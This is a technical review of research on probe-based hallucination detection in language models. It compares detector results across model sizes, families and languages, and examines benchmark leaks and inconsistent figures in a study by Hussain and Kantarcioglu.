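The paper's comparison with document retrieval also suggests this. In that comparison, PC-LDCD averaged only 0.29 on TriviaQA for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, while the main results give 0.60 and 0.81 for the same models. The paper does not explain the difference, but it would make sense if the models wrote all the answers themselves in the retrieval comparison.

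The corruption rate of 56.5% is better read as how often rewriting failed to preserve a reference answer than as how often steering turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. If a supplied answer is right and the model does not know it, almost any rewriting will count as corruption, whether or not steering did any harm. Some "corrupted" answers are also not wrong. One of the paper's examples replaces "Bechuanaland" with "Before 1966, Botswana was known as Bechuanaland", followed by some history, and another replaces "CASTLE BAR" with a correct sentence about Castlebar. Only the third example, where the method changes Kent to Hampshire, is a real error.

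The Whisper study is stronger evidence that gating limits side effects, because it starts from the model's own transcripts. On the large model, always-on projection raised the word error rate on clear speech by 8.9 points, and gated projection raised it by 2.1.

### Uneven gains on TruthfulQA

PC-LDCD's results on TruthfulQA differ sharply between models. True+Info, the paper's combined measure of truthful and informative answers, again starts at 0.50 by design. The last column doesn't have the problem of a fixed starting value, because it gives the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model ranks the best answer first.

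| Model | How often the gate fired | True+Info | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.9% | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.4% | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.33 → 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.34 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.51 |

The table captions describe the gate rate as a share of prompts, but the appendix defines it as a share of generation steps. The same rates also appear beside the results for the other datasets, so they may be averages. If they refer to prompts, a perfect gate would fire on 50% of them, because half the answers are wrong. The gate for Llama-3.2-1B, with a rate of 77.9%, would then have fired on at least 56% of the correct answers, giving a weak model the chance to replace them with its own.

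The gains follow detector quality more closely than model size. The 4-billion-parameter model gained more than the two larger ones, and PCNET's AUROC on TruthfulQA, which ranged from 0.66 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.81 for Qwen3-4B, ranks the four models in the same order as their True+Info scores. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a gate is unlikely to be more selective than the detector it relies on.

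The choice of correction method made less difference. For Qwen3-4B with the same gate, SADI reached 0.76 and AdaSteer 0.75, compared with 0.78 for PC-LDCD. AdaSteer was designed for refusing harmful requests, so its score again suggests that much of the gain comes from replacing the supplied wrong answers. The paper does not report truthfulness and informativeness separately, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 0.78 comes from better answers and how much from changes in how often the model refuses.

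Very small models also gained little from SADI in its original tests. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with two options per question, SADI raised the accuracy of BLOOMZ-7B from 70.8% to 78.8%. The 3-billion-parameter version stayed at 79.2%. The versions with 1.1 billion and 560 million parameters rose from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 51.8% and 54.4% respectively.

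## Detection across model sizes and families

In several of these tests, correction helped the smallest models least, perhaps because their errors are harder to detect. Whether small models' errors are harder to detect depends on which model's hidden states the detector uses. Most detectors use those of the model that wrote the answer, but researchers have also tried applying a detector trained on one model to another, and having a small model read text that a different model wrote. Model size matters to a different degree in each of these three setups.

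### A probe inside each model

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, ran the same probes on twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. One was a version of SAPLMA that uses logistic regression instead of the original neural network. The other was their layer-difference probe, which measures how hidden states change on their way up through the model. It takes the layers at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the model's depth and averages each one's hidden states over the answer's tokens. For a lower layer $a$ and a higher layer $b$, it then computes

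$$\phi_{ab} = \Big[\,\bar h^{(b)} - \bar h^{(a)},\ \ \cos\big(\bar h^{(a)}, \bar h^{(b)}\big),\ \ \big\lVert \bar h^{(b)} - \bar h^{(a)}\big\rVert\,\Big]$$

Four layers form six pairs, and a logistic regression uses the features from all six. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 coordinates, this gives 49,164 features per answer.

The table gives AUROC on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. HaluBench consists of questions from several fields, with answers that an automatic judge marked as pass or fail.

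| Model | Parameters (billions) | TruthfulQA: SAPLMA | TruthfulQA: layer differences | HaluBench: SAPLMA | HaluBench: layer differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 0.656 | 0.628 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.751 | 0.729 | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.894 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.855 | 0.880 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.634 | 0.590 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
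| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.600 | 0.935 | 0.913 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | 0.711 | 0.629 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 70 | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 0.703 | 0.654 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Mistral Small | 24 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 0.677 | 0.647 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.900 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that model size affects detection on TruthfulQA but not on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA averages 0.675 for the five models with up to 8 billion parameters and 0.728 for the seven larger ones. Excluding Qwen2.5-72B lowers the larger models' average to 0.704 and nearly halves the gap.

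Comparisons within a family are fairer because the models share more of their design and training. SAPLMA's score on TruthfulQA rises by 9.5 points from the 8-billion to the 70-billion Llama, by 3.5 points between the two Qwen3 models and by 2.1 points between the two Gemmas. Only the Llama increase is clearly larger than the sampling error, which is about 2 points either way for the 70-billion model alone. But the two Llamas come from different releases, so size may not explain the whole increase. The Qwen3 increase disappears with the layer-difference probe.

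Detection scores can differ considerably between models of similar size. With SAPLMA on TruthfulQA, the three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters range from 0.729 to 0.874. Phi-4-mini, the smallest of the twelve models, scores 0.703, which is higher than both Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, even though Mixtral is twelve times its size.

On HaluBench, the two smallest models are close to the best. With SAPLMA, Gemma-3-4b scores 0.895 and Phi-4-mini 0.891, compared with 0.911 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.885 for Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model scores higher within the Llama and Gemma families but lower within Qwen3.

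These results are weaker evidence about each model's own errors than they seem. On TruthfulQA, all twelve models read the same supplied answers. The paper describes the HaluBench answers as freely generated, but it lists a single set of 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers, and twelve models writing their own answers would not all produce that split. If the answers were fixed, the comparison shows how well each model's hidden states reflect whether text it did not write is true. A text-only baseline also scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may account for part of the models' scores. The same caution applies to PCNET's lowest TruthfulQA score, which came from its smallest model.

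Tool calls are a better test because each model makes its own mistakes. A tool call is a structured instruction to other software, such as a request to book a flight on a given date, and it can contain a wrong value even when its format is correct. In a 2026 talk, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, reported the test AUROC of probes that detect incorrect tool calls in 15 models on BFCL, a standard benchmark for this task. Four families include a smaller and a larger model:

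| Family | Smaller model | AUROC | Larger model | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 8 billion | 0.867 | 70 billion | 0.916 |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 billion | 0.744 | 14 billion | 0.899 |
| xLAM-2 | 8 billion | 0.769 | 70 billion | 0.823 |
| CoALM | 8 billion | 0.910 | 70 billion | 0.840 |

In three of the four model families, detection works better in the larger model, and in the fourth it works worse. The two smallest models tested, Phi-4-mini and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3, have the lowest scores of all 15, at 0.744 and 0.749. But the eight models with 8 billion parameters range from 0.759 to 0.910. Some of that variation comes from fine-tuning alone. Hermes 3 and xLAM-2, both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, score 0.823 and 0.769, compared with 0.867 for Llama-3.1-8B itself. The models also make different errors at different rates, so the detection task differs between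 models.

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) also had models answer questions themselves and used GPT-4o to label the answers. On TruthfulQA in English, a detector scored 0.67 with the smallest of their six models, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, and 0.70 with the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. The best score, 0.83, came from the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23. Overall, the evidence suggests that detection may get somewhat harder below about 4 billion parameters, but that the choice of model matters at least as much as its size.

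Lying differs from hallucinating in that the model states something it represents as false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that when a prompt had induced the lie, all four of their detectors improved with model capability across 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Very small models may contain signs of uncertainty that do not show in their answers. In one informal experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a similarly small Qwen2.5 model were asked about the freezing point of water on the fictional "Planet Xylon". Such models tend to answer confidently instead of objecting. The experiment converted each layer's hidden state directly into token probabilities and added up the probabilities of words such as "unknown" and "fictional". Compared with the total for a question about real conditions, this total jumped at layer 11 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, then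 fell in later layers. Replacing the output of selected attention heads with their output on the real question lowered the total by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen.

The experiment used only a few prompts, all with invented names, and the attention head it examined most closely responded to the invented words. The signal may therefore reflect unfamiliar names rather than uncertainty about the answer. The experiment also did not test whether the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

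### Moving a detector to another model

A probe normally works only on the model that supplied its training data. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of research on hallucination detection, notes that detectors based on internal features are often specific to one architecture, layer or checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Even updating a model may therefore require a new probe.

A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B cannot be applied directly to Llama-3.1-8B because it has the wrong number of weights. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 coordinates per hidden state, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates.

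A probe trained on one model may not work on another, even one of matching size, because each model develops its own arrangement of coordinates during training. Suppose models A and B both use two coordinates. In model A, hallucinated answers lie at (3,0) and correct ones at (0,3), and in model B the positions are reversed. A probe trained on model A might subtract the second coordinate from the first and treat a high result as a hallucination. On model B, every correct answer would score 3 and every hallucinated one −3, so the probe's AUROC would be 0.

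Sharma and colleagues tested both obstacles with LOTUS, which compresses each answer's hidden states to 896 numbers whatever the model's original dimensions. This solves the problem of size. But LOTUS fits its compression separately to each model, so the tenth number for Qwen and the tenth for Llama have no shared meaning. To translate between them, the researchers used matched pairs of unlabelled responses and ridge regression, which finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

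$$\sum_i \big\lVert \phi_i^{\text{source}} - W\,\phi_i^{\text{target}} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_i^{\text{source}}$ is the compressed representation from the model the detector was trained on, and $\phi_i^{\text{target}}$ is the matching representation from the new model. The detector then classifies $W\phi^{\text{target}}$ as if it came from the original model.

| Transfer and dataset | Trained on the new model | Transferred with alignment | Transferred without alignment |
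| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

With alignment, the transferred detector came within 2 to 6 points of one trained on the new model. Without alignment, it did slightly worse than guessing on TyDiQA. The aligned detector also scored 0.78 to 0.85 when only answers to the same question were compared, so its performance did not come only from identifying hard questions.

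Alignment reduces the need for labels but requires hidden states from both models, so it does not work with closed models. The test covered only two models of nearly equal size. It remains unknown whether a detector from a 70-billion-parameter model would work on a 1-billion-parameter model.

### From one language to another

When a model switches languages, the number and order of its hidden-state dimensions stay the same, but the hidden states may move to a different region. Alansari and colleagues tested whether detectors still work after such a switch, using 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic.

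Their detector takes every second layer and measures how much the hidden states and attention weights change from one selected layer to the next. It averages these changes over the answer's tokens, adds statistics on token probabilities, and passes everything to a small neural network. Arabic tokens tend to have lower probabilities than English ones, so the researchers rescaled the features separately in each language. This step needs a batch of answers in the new language, but not labels for them.

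| Model | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | English to English | Arabic to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |
| Ministral (8 billion) | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
| ALLaM (7 billion) | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
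| SILMA (9 billion) | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |

Each column heading lists the detector's training language first. The detector for Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, transferred almost without loss in both directions. The detector for SILMA, a version of Gemma-2-9B optimised for Arabic, worked well within Arabic but fell below chance in both transfers. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, arguing that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly than Arabic-focused models do. This pattern is plausible but not established, since the evidence comes from six models and fewer than 200 test questions.

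Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 when both the language and the dataset changed. These tests used HalluScore, an Arabic dataset on which some models were almost always wrong. Phi-4-mini had an F1 of 97.77% in all six runs. A detector that flagged every answer would get the same F1 if 9 of the 206 test answers were correct. An AUROC based on nine correct answers could change a lot if the detector scored one or two of them differently.

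Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, studied Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about supplied passages in English, Hindi and an artificial Hinglish. Singh made the Hinglish by replacing up to about 40% of the content words in the Hindi version with English ones. Probes trained on English answers scored 0.876 to 0.939 on Hinglish, and those trained on Hindi scored 0.939 to 0.991.

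The Hindi result is probably too favourable. The Hinglish questions are altered copies of the Hindi ones, and each probe was trained on all the Hindi data, so its training data included a version of every test question. For Mistral, the probe trained on Hindi even scored higher than one trained on Hinglish, 0.991 to 0.977.

The labels are another difficulty because Singh accepted an answer only if it shared enough words with the reference. A correct English answer to a Hindi question could therefore count as a hallucination, and a probe could then succeed by detecting the answer's language. Mistral gave only 17 acceptable answers to 2,242 Hindi questions. Llama-3.1-8B is the safest case because about 24% of its Hindi and Hinglish answers were acceptable. Its probes scored 0.953 and 0.963 after training on Hindi, and 0.898 and 0.924 after training on English.

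### A small model that reads other models' answers

A probe can also use the hidden states of a model that reads an answer it did not write. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) call this model an observer in *A Single Direction of Truth*. The observer needs only text, so it can check answers from a closed commercial model, as CORTEX does token by token.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested observers on RAGTruth, in which models answer from supplied documents. Their method has three steps:

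1. The observer reads the documents, the question and the finished answer in a single pass and generates nothing.
2. The software takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle and averages them over the answer's tokens. It ignores the documents' tokens, which are the same for good and bad answers.
3. It standardises the result, reduces it to 512 numbers by principal component analysis and applies logistic regression.

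In this setting, averaging across tokens beat using only the second-last token by 10 to 12 points, probably because an unsupported phrase can appear anywhere in a long answer.

They trained the probes on 15,090 answers and tested them on 2,700 others. The times are averages per answer on an A100.

| Observer | AUROC with 512 components | AUROC with all coordinates | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
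| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.851 | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.884 | 0.810 | 119 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.888 | 0.786 | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.801 | 198 ms |

The largest observer leads the smallest by only 1.5 points and takes more than three times as long. With all coordinates and the default penalty, the smallest observer leads instead. Larger models have longer hidden states, which make it easier for the probe to memorise its training answers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 5,120 coordinates, and the 3-billion-parameter one has 2,048. The probe on the 14-billion model scored 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on new ones. Tuning the penalty brought all four observers to between 0.886 and 0.900, even with every coordinate. Uncontrolled overfitting can therefore reverse a comparison of model sizes.

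Size made more difference when Rathmayr and colleagues asked the observer whether the documents supported the answer. The AUROC was 0.661 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.728 for the 14-billion-parameter one, both far below the probes. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.418, probably because the prompt did not suit it, since the researchers used the same untuned prompt for all models.

Detection did not consistently improve or worsen with the size of the model that wrote the answer. With the largest observer, the probe scored 0.842 on answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 0.916 on those from the 13-billion version and 0.865 on those from the 70-billion version. It scored lowest on GPT-4's answers, at 0.811. The average across the six answering models was 0.857, lower than the overall score of 0.894. Comparisons between models with very different hallucination rates, which ranged from 9%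 to 56%, raise the overall score.

All six models that wrote the outputs also appeared in the training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one out of training, the results were consistent with a loss of at most about 2 points. This is good evidence that the probe does not need training examples from each model, although all six models date from 2023.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached nearly the opposite conclusion on RAGTruth. With Llama-3.3-70B as the observer, SAPLMA scored 0.46 and the layer-difference probe 0.47, no better than guessing. The low scores are probably mainly due to the small dataset, which had only 500 labelled answers for training and testing combined. A 3-billion-parameter observer with many more labels did far better, but the probes also differed in other ways, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of training data.

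*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) extended the range of reader models down to half a billion parameters. For each answer, the software measures how much each attention head attends to the source document, how widely it spreads that attention, and the norm of the hidden states at each layer. It also computes some features from the text alone. Several standard classifiers then produce a combined prediction.

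The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth, the medical dataset MedHallu, and ANLI. ANLI tests whether one text follows from another, using examples written to be difficult.

| Reader | RAGTruth | MedHallu | ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.886 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.819 | 0.952 | 0.881 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.814 | 0.965 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.824 | 0.977 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.990 | 0.938 |
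| Llama-3-8B | 0.819 | 0.983 | 0.917 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.927 |

On RAGTruth, the scores span only 2.3 points, although the largest model is eighteen times the size of the smallest. The 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion one by half a point, a result the paper emphasizes, but that gap is too small to be meaningful with about 2,260 test answers. On MedHallu and ANLI, the larger model did better in all three families, by up to 5 points.

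The flat result on RAGTruth may partly reflect features that are the same whichever model reads the answer, such as the score from Vectara's text-based detector. Singh and colleagues note that attention features account for more than 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers. But those features also make up 85 to 96% of all the features, so their share is about what it would be if every feature were equally useful. A test without Vectara's detector would show whether its score contributes to the flat result.

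The paper also reports similar accuracy for six different writers. That comparison is uninformative because the processed data did not record who wrote each answer, and the six groups are artificial.

The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was between 67% and 70% for all seven readers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking tasks not used in its training. MiniCheck-FT5, a dedicated fact-checking model, reached 75%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to training on source documents cut to 1,200 characters, when those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000.

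Observer size matters more when detecting the error requires reasoning. O'Neill and colleagues wrote a set of short stories in which the last sentence may contradict something earlier, such as a bald character going for a haircut. Their probe's best F1 was 0.70 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 as observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67, so the smaller observer barely improved on that. On news summaries with invented details, the same 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.98. A small observer may therefore be adequate for detecting details that are absent from the source but miss contradictions it has to infer.

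A probe that uses an observer still depends on a particular model. Rathmayr and colleagues expect a probe trained on one observer to fail on another. The observer's numerical precision also has to match the precision used in training. When they accidentally ran an observer at a different precision, AUROC fell by 2 to 16 points. This matters on phones and laptops, where people often compress a model's parameters to save memory.

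An observer also cannot measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. If one model answers "1987" because it has learned the date and another answers "1987" by guessing, the observer receives identical text and gives both answers the same score. A probe inside each model might tell them apart. This limitation matters little when a source document is available, because whether the document supports "1987" does not depend on how the model produced the answer.

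Without a document, the observer can use only what it learned in training, and a small observer may not have learned the date either. It can still help if it has learned facts that the writer has not, as the small gain from a 3-billion-parameter reader in the earlier experiments on repeated errors suggests.

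## When a benchmark score comes from the text and not the model

Many benchmarks supply ready-made right and wrong answers, so the model under test writes nothing and every detector can judge only the text it is given. If the right and wrong answers differ in wording, a probe can learn the wording, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it would catch the model's own mistakes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that this fault explains much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. Their evidence is good for one popular dataset, HaluEval, but some of their other results have the same fault or contradict each other.

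### How wording can reveal the label

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took 10,000 questions and their correct answers from HotpotQA for the question-answering part of its benchmark. For each question, ChatGPT was given the correct answer and a background text, generated two plausible wrong answers, and selected the more convincing one.

The right and wrong answers therefore come from different sources. The prompt also allowed the wrong answer to be about five words longer. For a question about which city 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are in, the right answer is three words, "New York City", and the false one is a 13-word sentence that places both buildings in Albany. A detector that only counted words could flag the false answer.

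The wrong answers are still plausible. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether individual answers were hallucinated, it was right only 62.6% of the time. But a probe, unlike ChatGPT, is trained on labelled answers from the benchmark, so it can succeed by finding any regular difference between the correct and hallucinated ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu focus on a more obvious leak. They write that the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer in four of their six datasets. This leak depends on how a researcher formats the data, since the original HaluEval test shows the model one randomly chosen answer at a time. Showing one answer prevents a direct comparison but doesn't remove the difference in authorship between correct and hallucinated answers.

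### A control that uses only text

To measure the leak, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compute a word-overlap score without running a language model:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with common words weighted less. This control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper treats a detector's result as an artifact of the dataset if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

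The control uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector would not have. Suppose the reference is "U.S. Highway 60" and all words have equal weight. A right answer with the same wording has a similarity of 1. The wrong answer "U.S. Highway 70" shares two of its three words, so its similarity is only 0.67, and this lower score identifies it as wrong.

The comparison is fair if the prompt contains the reference, because the model can then compare the two answers too. Otherwise, 0.98 overstates what a detector could learn from wording alone. The formula also gives one number per pair of answers, and the paper does not explain how to turn that number into a score for each answer.

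### The layer-difference probe and its rerun

The main detector in this comparison is the layer-difference probe introduced in the previous section. For each pair of its four layers, it uses the difference between the two averaged hidden states, their cosine similarity and the length of the difference. If the average is (1, 2) at the lower layer and (4, 6) at the higher one, the features for that pair are (3, 4, 0.99, 5).

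Most of these features are redundant. The difference between layers 1 and 4 is the sum of the differences between neighbouring layers, so three difference vectors determine all six. A logistic regression on the four original averages could also form any of these differences through its weights. Only the six cosines and six lengths add anything to such a probe. A simpler version that joins the averages from three layers did at least as well, averaging 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench across twelve models, compared with 0.669 and 0.879 for the layer-difference probe.

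On HaluEval with supplied answers, the layer-difference probe scored 0.96 using Llama-3.3-70B. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran the test with answers the model generated freely, the probe scored 0.62. Similarly, in an earlier pilot by Lee and colleagues, a mean-shift direction fell to chance on a model's own answers.

The drop of 0.34 may have more than one cause. The rerun changed who wrote the answers, and probably also the labels, the share of wrong answers and the difficulty of the errors. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than errors invented by ChatGPT, even when the wording doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. Whatever the cause, the 0.96 was a poor estimate of performance on the model's own answers. The paper reports inflation of "up to 0.43", but its only direct comparison is this rerun, on one dataset and one large model.

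### Twenty-two methods on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods with Llama-3.3-70B. On the other eleven models, including all the small ones, they ran only a few supervised probes and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with ten further samples to find contradictions. The near-chance results for most label-free methods come only from the 70-billion-parameter model.

The table gives AUROC for some of the methods. "Joined layers" is the simpler version of the layer-difference probe. "Activation variance" is a probe trained on the variance of each hidden-state coordinate across ten sampled answers.

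| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| Layer-difference probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Joined layers | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
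| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The supervised probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, well above the text control. But the probes learned from labelled examples and the control is a fixed formula, so a text classifier trained on the same examples might narrow the gap. On TruthfulQA, the layer-difference probe scored only 0.04 above the control, which makes its result an artifact under the paper's rule.

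Datasets that supply one right and one wrong answer to each question make some label-free methods look worse than they are. EigenScore depends only on the question and the model's own samples, so both answers get the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5 however well the method predicts the model's own errors. The published AUROC is 0.5 on HaluEval and MedHallu. The 0.59 on TruthfulQA does not fit this explanation unless the samples differed between the two answers. Semantic entropy has the same problem.

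Another result suggests an implementation error. The paper describes a method called ACT as a logistic regression fitted to joined hidden states, and it describes the joined-layers probe in almost the same way. Yet ACT scored 0.48 on HaluEval and 0.62 on HaluBench, while the probe scored 0.95 and 0.91. The two may use different tokens or layers, but the paper does not explain so large a gap.

### Who wrote the answers

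Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat RAGTruth and HaluBench as their clean datasets, in which "the model produces the response freely". The papers that introduced these datasets, however, show that none of the twelve tested models wrote the answers in them.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. Two people independently marked the unsupported passages in each response, and they agreed on whether there were any in 91.8% of responses. The hallucinations are natural, but when Llama-3.3-70B processes a response written by Llama-2, the hidden states are Llama-3.3-70B's and cannot show how certain Llama-2 was.

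HaluBench is even further from free generation. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled it from existing datasets:

| Source | Examples | Author of the right answers | Author of the wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four datasets on finance, COVID-19, biomedicine and reading comprehension | 4,000 | the datasets | GPT-4o, by altering right answers |
| HaluEval | about 10,000 | HotpotQA | ChatGPT |
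| RAGTruth | 900 | six language models | the same six models |

About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, the dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reject as contaminated. If they drew their 500 HaluBench examples at random, about 335 came from HaluEval. They also include a method that they say needs supplied answers, and it scores 0.97 on HaluBench.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) classifies the datasets in the same way. It lists HaluEval and HaluBench among those whose wrong answers were deliberately generated with a language model, and RAGTruth among those with natural outputs. The probes' score of 0.91 on HaluBench is good evidence that hidden states can help distinguish right from wrong answers when the answers are supplied. But only one of the layer-difference probe's results, the 0.62 on HaluEval, concerns answers that the tested model wrote.

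Rathmayr and colleagues scored far higher on RAGTruth than Hussain and Kantarcioglu, probably in large part because they had a larger training set, but the choice of tasks may also matter. In Niu and colleagues' counts, 68.6% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with about 29% of the other responses. A detector that only recognised business descriptions, and scored them all above the other responses, would have an AUROC of 0.68 on the full dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their subset as news and questions, and 31% of its responses are hallucinated, so it probably excludes the business descriptions, and a detector could not use this shortcut there.

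### Results that contradict each other

Several important numbers in the paper by Hussain and Kantarcioglu appear with different values in different places.

| Result | One value | Conflicting value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score on RAGTruth | 0.57 in the text | 0.78 in the results table |
| Text control on HaluBench | about 0.50 in a figure | 0.77 in the results table |
| HaloScope on HaluBench | at most 0.62 in the text | 0.67 in the results table |
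| Layer-difference probe on HaluEval | 0.96 in the results table | 0.91 and 0.64 in other tables |
| Layer-difference probe on MedHallu | 0.55 in the results table | 0.89 and 0.40 in other tables |

The 0.78 for activation variance on RAGTruth matters most because, if it is correct, the claim that no method exceeds 0.57 on this dataset is false. It is unclear from the published results whether it is correct, since the full results table repeats the 0.78 but its summary row gives 0.57 as the best score.

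The data split could explain this number. The researchers balanced the labels but do not mention keeping all answers to the same question on one side of the split. Activation variance depends on the model's samples, so different answers to one question may share the same features. RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt, and a difficult prompt may cause several models to hallucinate. A probe trained on some of those responses could recognise the prompt and predict the labels of the rest from it.

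The same flaw would have the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, where each question has one right and one wrong answer. A probe that learned to associate a question with "right" would then receive the same features with the wrong answer. That could explain the score of 0.27, which is far below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead suggest that the model repeats popular misconceptions consistently, which reverses the usual link between variance and error. But a trained probe should have learned the reversed link from its labels.

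For the text control on HaluBench, 0.77 is more credible than the 0.50 given in a figure, because the paper uses 0.77 to calculate the layer-difference probe's lead of 0.144. The same figure gives 81% as the share of variation in detector scores that the control explains on the four supplied-answer datasets, but that number cannot come from the full results table. The control has only one value per dataset, while the scores of the 22 methods differ widely within each dataset, so it can explain at most about 5% of their variation.

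An 80/20 split leaves only 100 RAGTruth examples for testing, so a detector that guesses would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. The published confidence intervals are narrower and match what a test on all 500 examples would give, perhaps because of cross-validation. A score of 0.57 is indistinguishable from guessing with 100 examples but slightly better than guessing with 500. The paper states in one place that no method significantly exceeds chance on RAGTruth and in another that its perturbation method does.

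### Moving a probe to another dataset

A probe that detects hallucination in general should work on datasets it was not trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained the layer-difference probe on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. The average AUROC over these 30 combinations is 0.50, the same as guessing.

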